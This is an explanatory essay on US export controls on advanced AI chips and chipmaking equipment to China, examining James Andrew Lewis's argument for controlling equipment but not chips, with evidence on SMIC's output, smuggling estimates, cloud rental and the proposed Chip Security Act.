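# James Andrew Lewis on the US Chip Export Controls Against China

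## The 2022 and 2023 rules, and who James Lewis is

Since 7 October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. The rules are export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces such controls, issued the rules and tightened them on 17 October 2023. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat who ran the Strategic Technologies Program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, welcomed the restrictions when they appeared. He continued to support the controls on machines but came to argue that the controls on chips do the United States more harm than good.

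### Chips and the machines that make them

A chip is a sliver of semiconductor material, usually silicon, that can carry billions of microscopic switches called transistors. An AI chip is a high-performance processor that trains and runs AI models by doing a very large number of simple calculations at once. The A100, from the American company Nvidia, was the standard example in 2022. Developers train a large model on thousands of these chips in a data centre, so they care how fast the chips exchange data as well as how fast each one calculates.

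Chipmaking equipment is the machinery inside a chip factory, or fab. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), a survey of the rules for the American Society of International Law, describes how chips are made. A manufacturer coats a thin wafer of silicon, projects a pattern onto it with ultraviolet light, etches the pattern to form transistors and connects them into circuits. This can take two months and thousands of steps. A fab costs billions of dollars, and a single machine can cost more than a hundred million. Only a few firms build the most advanced machines, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands.

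A country can therefore own chips that it cannot make. Buying them takes money and a willing seller, while making them takes the whole set of machines and continued help from the machines' suppliers. Gregory Allen of CSIS points out in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022) that the suppliers' engineers often stay on at the fab to give advice, find faults and make repairs. When the rules came out, China was in roughly the position of owning chips it could not make. Allen cites an estimate that Nvidia had 95 per cent of AI chip sales there. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors, had only that year begun mass production of 14-nanometre chips, eight years after Intel. (The nanometre figure names a generation of manufacturing technology; smaller is newer.) The United States made none of the most advanced chips either, and its leverage came from chip design, design software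 and machines.

### The rules of October 2022

BIS gave mainly military reasons. It said in its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to produce weapons of mass destruction, speed up military planning, improve autonomous weapons and commit human rights abuses. In the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS added that China's ability to make such chips at home would be contrary to American interests. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had dropped the old policy of staying a couple of generations ahead of competitors. He said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

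The rules also covered civilian buyers. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to remove the barriers between its commercial and defence industries, and BIS argued that this makes it hard for an exporter to tell where goods will end up.

For chips, BIS set a threshold with two parts. A chip needed a licence only if it met both:

- computing power of 4,800 or more, counted as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation;
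- a data-transfer rate to and from other chips of 600 gigabytes per second or more.

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Multiplying speed by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, so 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. The second condition exempted chips for video game consoles, which calculate fast but do not need the connections of a data-centre chip. BIS reviewed applications for chips above the threshold under a "presumption of denial", so in practice the licence requirement was a ban.

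The equipment controls worked differently. BIS put certain advanced machines on its control list. It also required a licence for any item under its jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the exporter knew that it would go into making chips at a Chinese fab that had passed one of three limits:

- logic chips, the kind that process data, at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, with "non-planar" transistors that stand up from the surface of the silicon;
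- DRAM, a computer's short-term memory, with a half-pitch (half the spacing between repeated features) of 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash, used for long-term storage, with 128 layers or more.

Chinese-owned fabs faced the presumption of denial. BIS judged fabs owned by foreign multinationals case by case and gave one-year licences to Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. It also restricted the parts Chinese firms would need to build their own chipmaking equipment.

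The rules restricted American know-how as well as American goods. A "US person", which can be an individual or a company, now needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips at these fabs, for instance by servicing a machine or arranging a shipment, even if they did not know what the chips were for. Many American executives, engineers and scientists in China's chip industry soon resigned, lost their jobs or moved to other posts, according to the American Society of International Law's survey.

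BIS applied its controls to foreign-made goods through the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers an item made abroad if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major components are direct products of such technology or software. Every advanced fab depends on American equipment, so a Taiwanese manufacturer needs an American licence to ship a controlled AI chip to China. BIS wrote one version of the rule for advanced chips, another for Chinese supercomputers, and a third for 28 Chinese organisations already on its Entity List, a register of foreign parties that face extra licensing requirements.

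Dutch and Japanese toolmakers were a weak point in the controls, since they might learn to build machines without American technology. Officials who briefed reporters before the announcement conceded that no ally had promised to adopt similar measures and that unilateral controls would become less effective over time, as Nellis, Freifeld and Alper (2022) reported in *U.S. aims to hobble China's chip industry with sweeping new export rules*.

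### The A100, the A800 and the 2023 update

Nvidia's response shows how much depended on the exact wording of the chip threshold. Its A100 chip performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 624 trillion at 8 bits, according to Nvidia's datasheet. Multiplying either number of trillions by its bit length gives 4,992, a little above the limit of 4,800. The chip's transfer rate is 600 gigabytes per second, exactly at the limit, so it met both conditions and needed a licence.

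A month after the rules came out, Nvidia confirmed it was offering Chinese customers a substitute, the A800. It transferred data at 400 gigabytes per second, according to Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022). Its other main specifications were identical or nearly identical to the A100's, HotHardware reported in *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. The A800's computing power was still about 4,992, but it no longer met the second condition, so Nvidia could sell it freely. This was a legal workaround, a sale that stays within the letter of the rules but defeats their purpose.

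| | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power (limit: 4,800) | 4,992 | about 4,992 |
| Transfer rate (2022 limit: 600 GB/s) | 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| Licence for China, 2022 rule | needed | not needed |
| Licence for China, 2023 rule | needed | needed |

Assessments differ on how much the slower connection limited Chinese buyers. Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, told Reuters that it was a clear downgrade for a data centre where thousands of chips work together. A year later, BIS decided that chips of this kind could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (Reinsch, Schleich and Denamiel, 2023) reports that the A800 became a top seller in China, which seems to support BIS's view.

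On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the transfer-rate condition. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, set out the new thresholds in an explainer. A chip designed or marketed for data centres now needs a regular licence if it meets either of two tests:

- total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more;
- TPP of 1,600 or more, together with a performance density of 5.92 or more.

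TPP is almost the same measure of computing power that BIS had used in 2022. The A800 has a TPP of about 4,992, which met the first test, so it now needed a licence whatever its density. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the parts of the chip that do the processing. CSET suggests that officials added it because Chinese companies could have trained large models on greater numbers of weaker chips, and preventing this with a lower TPP limit alone would also have caught old data-centre chips and consumer gaming chips. For example, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 and a processing area of 300 square millimetres has a density of about 6.7, so the seller needs a licence. A chip made with older technology that needs 700 square millimetres for the same computing power has a density of about 2.9, which leaves it outside the controls.

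BIS created a lighter procedure for data-centre chips just below these limits and for the most powerful gaming chips, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090. A company must apply at least 25 days before shipping any of these chips to China.

In the update, BIS also extended the chip controls to 43 more countries and to the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China or any other country under an American arms embargo. It added several dozen items to the equipment controls, largely to match new Japanese and Dutch restrictions, as Benson (2023) explains in *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls*. It did not stop Chinese companies from renting time on advanced chips through foreign cloud services, but asked for public comment on the problem.

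The aims stayed much the same, with more emphasis on AI. In the new chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS wrote that China wanted advanced chips to develop AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. BIS also said it had tried not to undercut American technological leadership or interfere unduly with trade. Lewis's later criticism is mostly about that last point.

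### James Lewis and his writings on the controls

Lewis had spent part of his government career writing export policy. He was a diplomat and a member of the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the US civil service, and he worked on policy for high-tech exports to China, including semiconductors, according to CSIS's profile *James Andrew Lewis*. He was also a delegate to the talks that created the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 1996 agreement under which member states coordinate export controls on arms and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. *James A. Lewis*, a profile from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), credits him with co-drafting the agreement's text and with writing rules to liberalize exports of encryption and reconnaissance satellites.

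Lewis was a senior vice president at CSIS and director of its Strategic Technologies Program when the 2022 rules came out. He is now a non-resident senior adviser there and a distinguished fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, another Washington think tank.

His views on the chip and equipment controls appear mainly in one interview and three written pieces:

- October 2022, the Reuters interview. On the day of the announcement Lewis told Nellis and colleagues that the rules "will set the Chinese back years", though China would not give up on chipmaking. He compared them to the tough regulations of the height of the Cold War.
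- 2023, "The Semiconductor Conundrum", in the magazine *Security Management*. Lewis calls it the right strategic choice to have cut China's ties with the American chip industry in October 2022. He already expects it to be harder to deny China chips than to slow its efforts to make them.
- 2023, "Rethinking Technology Transfer Policy toward China", a CSIS white paper. Lewis argues that export controls are inadequate by themselves, and that Western countries should concentrate on keeping China from profiting by technology it acquired illicitly. The Japan External Trade Organization, a Japanese government body, supported the paper.
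- Undated, "The End of Export Controls", a short CSIS commentary. This is his plainest statement of the split position: sell China the chips and withhold the technology for producing them. He cannot have written it before 2023, because he credits American work with Japan and the Netherlands on equipment, and the three governments reached their arrangement in January of that year. It shares whole passages with the white paper, so the two probably date from about the same time.

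Lewis does not comment on the October 2023 update in any of these, and he may have finished all three written pieces before it appeared. His case against chip controls seems to apply more strongly to a rule that covers more chips, but that is an inference.

Other CSIS authors did assess the rules, but CSIS takes no policy positions, so their views are their own. Allen, who worked in the programme that Lewis directed, called the 2022 package an "astutely targeted step forward" and defended the chip and equipment controls as parts of a single design. Lewis came to reject one of these two sets of controls but still supported the other.

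## Why Lewis backed controls on chipmaking equipment

Lewis argued for limits on chipmaking equipment before the 2022 rules. In 2021 he sent the Commerce Department a comment on the chip supply chain, which CSIS published as *Risks in the Semiconductor Manufacturing and Advanced Packaging Supply Chain*. He called the equipment a chokepoint because China could not make it, very few companies could, and a refusal to sell it would greatly slow China's effort to build a chip industry.

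Lewis described an "intermediate position" short of a full ban, in which the United States would block sales of the most advanced machines, allow sales of earlier generations, and negotiate much stricter controls with Europe and Japan. China had become by far the largest market for these machines, and American toolmakers warned that losing it would leave them less money for research. Lewis wanted the government to make up for this with subsidies, workforce programmes and joint research with allies. He also worried that a complete break would tempt other countries to replace American suppliers with their own.

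At that time Lewis was more willing to restrict chip sales than he later became. He thought the United States could safely sell China ordinary chips, but not chips for 5G phone networks.

### The argument as premises

Lewis's case, as he put it in 2021 and again in 2023, has three premises:

1. China cannot make the most advanced chipmaking equipment.
2. A few countries, all American allies or the United States itself, supply it.
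3. Foreign engineers, investors and employers gave China much of the know-how to use it.

If all three hold, cutting off both the machines and the know-how should delay China by years.

Lewis wrote in a 2021 comment that American companies had about half the equipment market and Japanese companies a quarter. In Security Management he wrote that companies from the two countries build three-quarters of the advanced equipment China needs. These shares understate the importance of the Netherlands. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and no American or Japanese machine can substitute for them. Lewis recognised this and called ASML's technology "irreplaceable".

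Lewis gave know-how even more weight than machines. Chinese scientists and technicians had learned chipmaking inside American companies, American venture capital firms had invested in Chinese chipmakers and advised them, and Taiwan had supplied executives and engineers. In a 2019 report, *China's Pursuit of Semiconductor Independence*, he wrote that the chief difficulty for Chinese firms was "not access to equipment" but lack of experience. This seems to conflict with his 2021 view of equipment as a chokepoint, but the two views are compatible if a chipmaker needs both equipment and experience. The 2022 rules restricted both, since they covered American staff as well as American machines.

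These premises explain why he told Nellis and colleagues in 2022 that the rules "will set the Chinese back years", and why in 2023 he judged cutting the ties "the right strategic choice". He did not say how many years, but in 2021 he had estimated that China would probably need a decade to create an industry of its own.

### The limits he set

Lewis expected the controls to have real effects, but not "immediate, comprehensive, or ultimately permanent" ones. Western companies had spent 40 years building China into their supply chains and still relied on Chinese firms to test and package chips. Controls on the Soviet Union were easier to enforce because the West traded very little with the Soviet bloc during the Cold War.

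He also thought the controls would work only if other suppliers joined. He listed Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany (or the European Union), and perhaps Singapore. He thought that Japan was supportive, that European governments were less committed, and that Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore wanted to keep selling chips.

Lewis wrote that the American rules would slow China's rise in chips without halting it, and that "what may stop China is its own policies". Similar efforts had succeeded in Taiwan and South Korea, so decades of Chinese spending with little result suggested to him that something systematic was wrong. He pointed to corruption, with five senior executives linked to the state chip fund under investigation, and to waste, with state bodies building "Potemkin fabs" to impress party leaders. He expected Xi Jinping's return to tighter state control of the economy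 to make these problems worse. In the 2019 report he had also argued that easy credit keeps inefficient firms alive and drains resources from better ones.

This part of his forecast looks weaker now than it did in 2023. Nikkei Asia reported in *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* (2026) that SMIC has become the world's third-largest contract chipmaker. An executive at one of SMIC's foreign equipment suppliers told Nikkei Asia that restrictions on equipment made it hard for Chinese chipmakers to expand quickly. That suggests the controls slowed expansion more than mismanagement did, although SMIC's growth does not prove that China spent its subsidies well.

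### What Japan and the Netherlands restricted

EUV machines print with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light, and the best of them, called immersion machines, sharpen the image with a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer.

The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, at the urging of the first Trump administration. In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly agreed to restrict some further lithography tools, though they never published the terms. Japan then put controls on a broader range of equipment, and the Netherlands began to require licences for advanced immersion machines. In *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) criticise the Dutch government for waiting until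 September 2024 to widen its controls, a delay they say gave Chinese firms two years to stockpile.

Allied controls are also narrower than American ones. Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, set out the differences for Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025):

- All three governments bar much the same list of machines from the whole of China, but the list omits some immersion machines that can help make advanced chips.
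- The United States blocks every American tool, however ordinary, from an advanced Chinese fab. Japan and the Netherlands block only certain advanced tools.
- American companies have stopped servicing equipment at these fabs. Allied companies mostly may continue, and they still keep staff on site at SMIC and Huawei facilities.

The difference over servicing matters most for Lewis's argument because he wanted to cut off foreign know-how, and the allies still supply a good deal of it.

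### How SMIC made Huawei's 7 nm chip

In 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made in China. The chip was much more advanced than the limit of 16 or 14 nanometres in the October 2022 rules. Matthew Schleich and William Reinsch explain in *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip* (2023), a CSIS commentary, that SMIC made the chip using DUV machines and a technique called multi-patterning.

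A DUV machine cannot print the finest features in one pass, so the manufacturer exposes the same layer two, three or four times to build up the pattern. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, a 7 nm chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen critical layers need repeated exposures. The extra exposures take machine time and create more chances for error. Schleich and Reinsch reported that the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, could be as low as 15 per cent. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said there was "no evidence" that China could make 7 nm chips at scale.

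Huawei's phone embarrassed Washington, but it was consistent with Lewis's prediction that the controls would delay China rather than stop it. SMIC was already making a simpler 7 nm chip for Bitcoin mining by July 2022, three months before the rules, so it made Huawei's processor by extending a skill it already had. Taiwan's TSMC had reached full-scale 7 nm production by 2019, about four years before Huawei's processor appeared. In a CSIS commentary, Lewis treated Huawei's Chinese-made chips as a warning about export controls in general, but he also wrote that the work with Japan and the Netherlands on equipment had "set China back years".

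### China's output in 2026

SMIC still makes its best chips with improved versions of its 7 nm process. In *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, Lee (2026) reports that a teardown of Huawei's newer Kirin 9030 phone processor found that its transistors are more tightly packed but that it is significantly less efficient than foreign rivals. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, puts SMIC's leading process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest generation of chips reaches about 224 million.

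Estimates of China's advanced chip production vary widely. In February 2026, Nikkei Asia's sources put it at under 20,000 wafers, presumably per month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. The research firm SemiAnalysis, in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, forecast that SMIC alone would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. The estimates may differ partly because SemiAnalysis forecast capacity rather than output. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, has reportedly started 7 nm production too, but heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

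The market research firm TrendForce estimates that around 20 per cent of the chips made with SMIC's newest processes work, which is why most Chinese designers of AI chips stay with an older, more reliable 7 nm process. SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Huawei AI processor, compared with about three months at TSMC for similar technology, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

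Epoch AI compares production of Huawei's Ascend AI chips with Nvidia's by converting both into the equivalent number of H100s, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022.

| Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Average per chip, in H100s | about 0.6 | about 3.9 |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with roughly a seventh of the computing power, so its total is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. This result does not depend much on the number of chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed two million Huawei chips for 2026 and still arrived at 4 per cent.

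Huawei's production has nearly doubled, from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026, but neither figure measures what China can make alone. Many of the 2025 chips contained processors from TSMC, some of which Huawei had obtained illegally through a shell company. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that most AI chips need, would support only about 240,000 of the 2026 chips. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that Chinese firms can supply.

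Analysts disagree about which shortage is worse. Epoch AI considers memory the main bottleneck, while Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, point to SMIC's limited production lines. Either view broadly supports Lewis's argument, because the controls restrict equipment for making both processors and advanced memory.

Two recent pieces of news from China are weaker evidence that it is catching up than they seem. Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, that SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But that figure includes older kinds of chip, which the controls mostly do not restrict. In September Huawei brought its next Ascend chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027. Epoch AI expects SMIC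 to make that chip with the same process as the current one, so the earlier date is little evidence of progress in manufacturing.

Lewis's premise that China cannot make the best equipment has held up well. China's own toolmakers are growing from a low base. They supplied 14 per cent of the domestic market in 2023, up from 6 per cent in 2020, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. As of that report, China had not produced a commercially viable DUV machine, let alone an EUV one. McGuire told Congress that a fab using only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing better than 90 nm chips, a generation first sold in 2004. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

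### Stockpiles, gaps and the counterfactual

Hawkish critics accept most of this but think the controls have delayed China less than they should have. The House committee found that Chinese firms spent $38 billion with the five leading toolmakers in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. ASML shipped 129 of the relevant immersion machines worldwide that year, and Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that about 90 went to China. They think China's machines can "almost certainly" print the 1.6 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) that Huawei wants for 2026.

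Much of this trade was legal. Many restrictions apply to named companies, so a new or unlisted firm can buy what SMIC cannot. Some of the fabs that make chips for Huawei are not on the Entity List, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Fuller (2023), in *Tech War or Phony War?*, blames "surprisingly loose" American licensing after October 2022 for SMIC's success with the Huawei phone chip. SMIC had already used the technique to make a Bitcoin chip, so it did not owe the technique to those licences, but they may well have helped it produce in volume.

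These objections also apply to Lewis's own proposal. American and allied policy ended up close to the intermediate position he had described in 2021. Governments barred the newest machines but still allowed sales of many older ones, which proved good enough to make 7 nm chips. Fedasiuk and Torres want governments to control machines by what they can make, whatever their age, and to stop ASML from servicing those already in China. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, expects that ending servicing would significantly degrade China's machines within a year (CNAS 2025).

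The defence of the controls depends on what China would have done without them. *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, a 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably bought many more. It adds that the Chinese government would have given SMIC more money, and that SMIC would probably have become the largest producer of advanced AI chips after TSMC. Nobody can check this directly, but it is plausible, given how much SMIC has managed with worse machines. The argument supports Lewis's focus on equipment. It gives less support to his praise for the 2022 and 2023 measures, since much of the delay it describes began when the Dutch refused to sell EUV machines in 2019.

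## Whether AI chips can be kept out of China, and whether it matters

Lewis claims that China will get AI chips despite the controls, and that keeping the chips out would not bring the military advantage that supporters of the controls expect. These claims need separate tests, because controls that stop only some chips can still be worth having if chips matter enough, while even fully effective controls are pointless if they do not.

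### Why Lewis expected chips to get through

Lewis thought chips would be harder to keep from China than the means of making them. He explained in Security Management that manufacturers make chips by the million and that buyers can get them directly, through brokers, or from smugglers. The contrast he drew with the Cold War, when East and West barely traded, applies to chips as well as to machines.

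Lewis cites as a precedent an American attempt in the early 2000s to limit China's access to processors for high-performance computers. Officials talked of keeping China "two generations behind". Lewis explains in his CSIS commentary that sales were hard to restrict because the industry made billions of chips, and that China could often use older chips instead of the newest ones.

The Cold War controls leaked too. Lewis mentions a Japanese firm that sold the Soviet Union machine tools for building quieter submarines. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom, the Western committee that coordinated those controls, argues, as its title suggests, that export controls are more difficult today.

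AI chips fit Lewis's description less well than ordinary processors do. Nvidia's estimated total for 2026 is 5.9 million, far fewer than billions. The chips are also expensive. In the largest American smuggling case, the price works out to about $31,000 a chip, including the servers that hold them. Training a large model also takes thousands of them in one place. But they are still much harder to track than the 129 immersion machines ASML shipped in 2024.

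Weak enforcement may also make the controls look less workable than they are. BIS has one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia, according to the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*. Congress could fix the staff shortage, which may account for some of the leakage, but it could not fix any leakage that comes from the nature of the trade.

### How many chips have reached China

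*AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described smuggling as limited but likely to grow if China-linked buyers organised it. Extrapolating from known cases, CNAS (2025) gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about 10 per cent of the computing power that China acquired that year for training AI models.

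The trade grew again in 2025. The Financial Times reported in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* that Chinese dealers had sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in three months. During that time, the US government was also blocking the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. The newspaper based the figure on sales contracts and accounts from people who knew of the deals.

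Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most detailed estimate so far. It gives a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers approached the total from both ends of the trade:

- **Chips leaving legal supply chains.** They added up allegations from indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. They reduced this for claims that may be false or overstated, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade. The result was about 530,000.
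- **Chips on sale in China.** They multiplied the likely number of dealers by the likely sales of each dealer, then added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. The result was about 700,000.

They drew a random value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, repeated the calculation many times, and averaged the two sets of results. Averaging skewed distributions this way raises the median, so the combined figure is close to the higher of the two.

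Epoch AI compares its results with the CNAS figure for 2024 and with an estimate by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. All three estimates are in H100 equivalents, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), Zakaria | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
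| Total to end of 2025 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million), Zakaria | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used parts of the CNAS model for its own count of dealers. The detection rate is also close to a guess, since Epoch AI based it partly on how often authorities catch tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

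Trade statistics provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Gaps like this can have innocent causes, such as different ways of recording goods in transit, but this one is very large.

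Searches of documents that name specific chips have found far fewer. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade, searched six months of Chinese procurement records and found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it also found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million. C4ADS says these counts almost certainly understate the trade.

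On this evidence, Lewis was right that many chips would get through, but less right that they would move through countless brokers. Two alleged schemes account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. One is the Super Micro case, described below. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that, according to Bloomberg, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Nobody has proved that Megaspeed's chips went to China, and Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none did. Large schemes are easier to notice, so the list probably overstates their share. Still, if a few big corporate buyers move much of the volume, investigators have a better chance of catching them than Lewis's account implies.

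Smuggling has not brought China close to equal access to AI chips. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that, since 2022, the United States has ended up with 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China with about 10 per cent, including the chips China makes itself. Smuggled chips also cost more. In one case Epoch AI lists, chips worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price resold for $103 million. A CNAS commentary (2025) describes the controls as a "speed bump" that nobody meant as a "brick wall", and they have met that more modest standard.

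Chinese developers also have difficulty getting enough chips into one place. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by another author at CSIS, estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. It argued that the totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough of its chips to build leading models. Chips smuggled in batches of a few hundred help less with this than their number suggests. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's large data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

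### The prosecutions of March 2026

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send servers containing controlled Nvidia chips to China. They allege that the defendants directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth of them went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* gives these figures and describes the manufacturer's compliance staff as deceived.

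The manufacturer is Super Micro Computer. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor linked to the company, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) that Super Micro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges. The third defendant was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

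Later that month prosecutors charged three more people with trying to buy chips for shipment to China through Thailand, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* puts the order at 600 chips worth $170 million. That would be more than $280,000 a chip, so the 600 were probably servers with several chips each. In CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia says the buyers failed its checks and received no chips from the company.

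Supporters and critics of the controls can both cite these cases. The first suggests that billions of dollars' worth of servers can leave the legal supply chain before anyone is charged. In the second, if Nvidia's account is right, a seller's ordinary checks stopped a large order. Such checks are easier with a product that has one dominant designer than with the commodity chips Lewis had in mind.

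### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting time on chips in foreign data centres. American rules generally allow this if the customer is not under sanctions and the use is not prohibited. Epoch AI does not count these rentals in its smuggling estimate.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a 2026 analysis, estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available for any customer to rent. Chinese companies use only part of this, but the rentable total is more than three times China's entire supply, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts at about 2.7 million H100 equivalents, including smuggled chips and Western cloud services.

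Some Chinese companies have gone abroad to use the chips. In March 2025 Chinese engineers took data to Malaysia to train AI models on Nvidia chips, planning to bring the finished models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Fortune (2025). Malaysia's government said it was checking such reports. Chinese ownership of companies outside China creates another gap in the controls. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation which found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

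Lewis does not discuss cloud services in his writings on the controls, but they are probably the best support for his view that a connected economy is hard to police. Finding out who is behind a rented account is much harder for a government than stopping a server at a port, especially when the data centre, its owner and the customer are in three different countries. But the United States has more power over a rented chip than over a sold one, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time.

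### Checking where chips are

The main proposal for better enforcement is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. It would require exporters to build security mechanisms, possibly including regular location checks, into advanced AI chips and to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

One method is to time how long a chip takes to reply to a signal from a computer at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a hundredth of a second means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. If a chip sold to a data centre in Malaysia could not answer a nearby computer quickly enough, BIS would have a reason to investigate. The check would not reveal who was using the chip, so it would do nothing about cloud access.

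The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in spring 2026. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that a group of companies endorsed it in June, when it was still before Congress. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, opposes the bill and calls the features costly and unproven. Nvidia says tracking would make foreign customers lose trust in it, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. But in December 2025, Nvidia announced its own technology that could meet some of the requirements.

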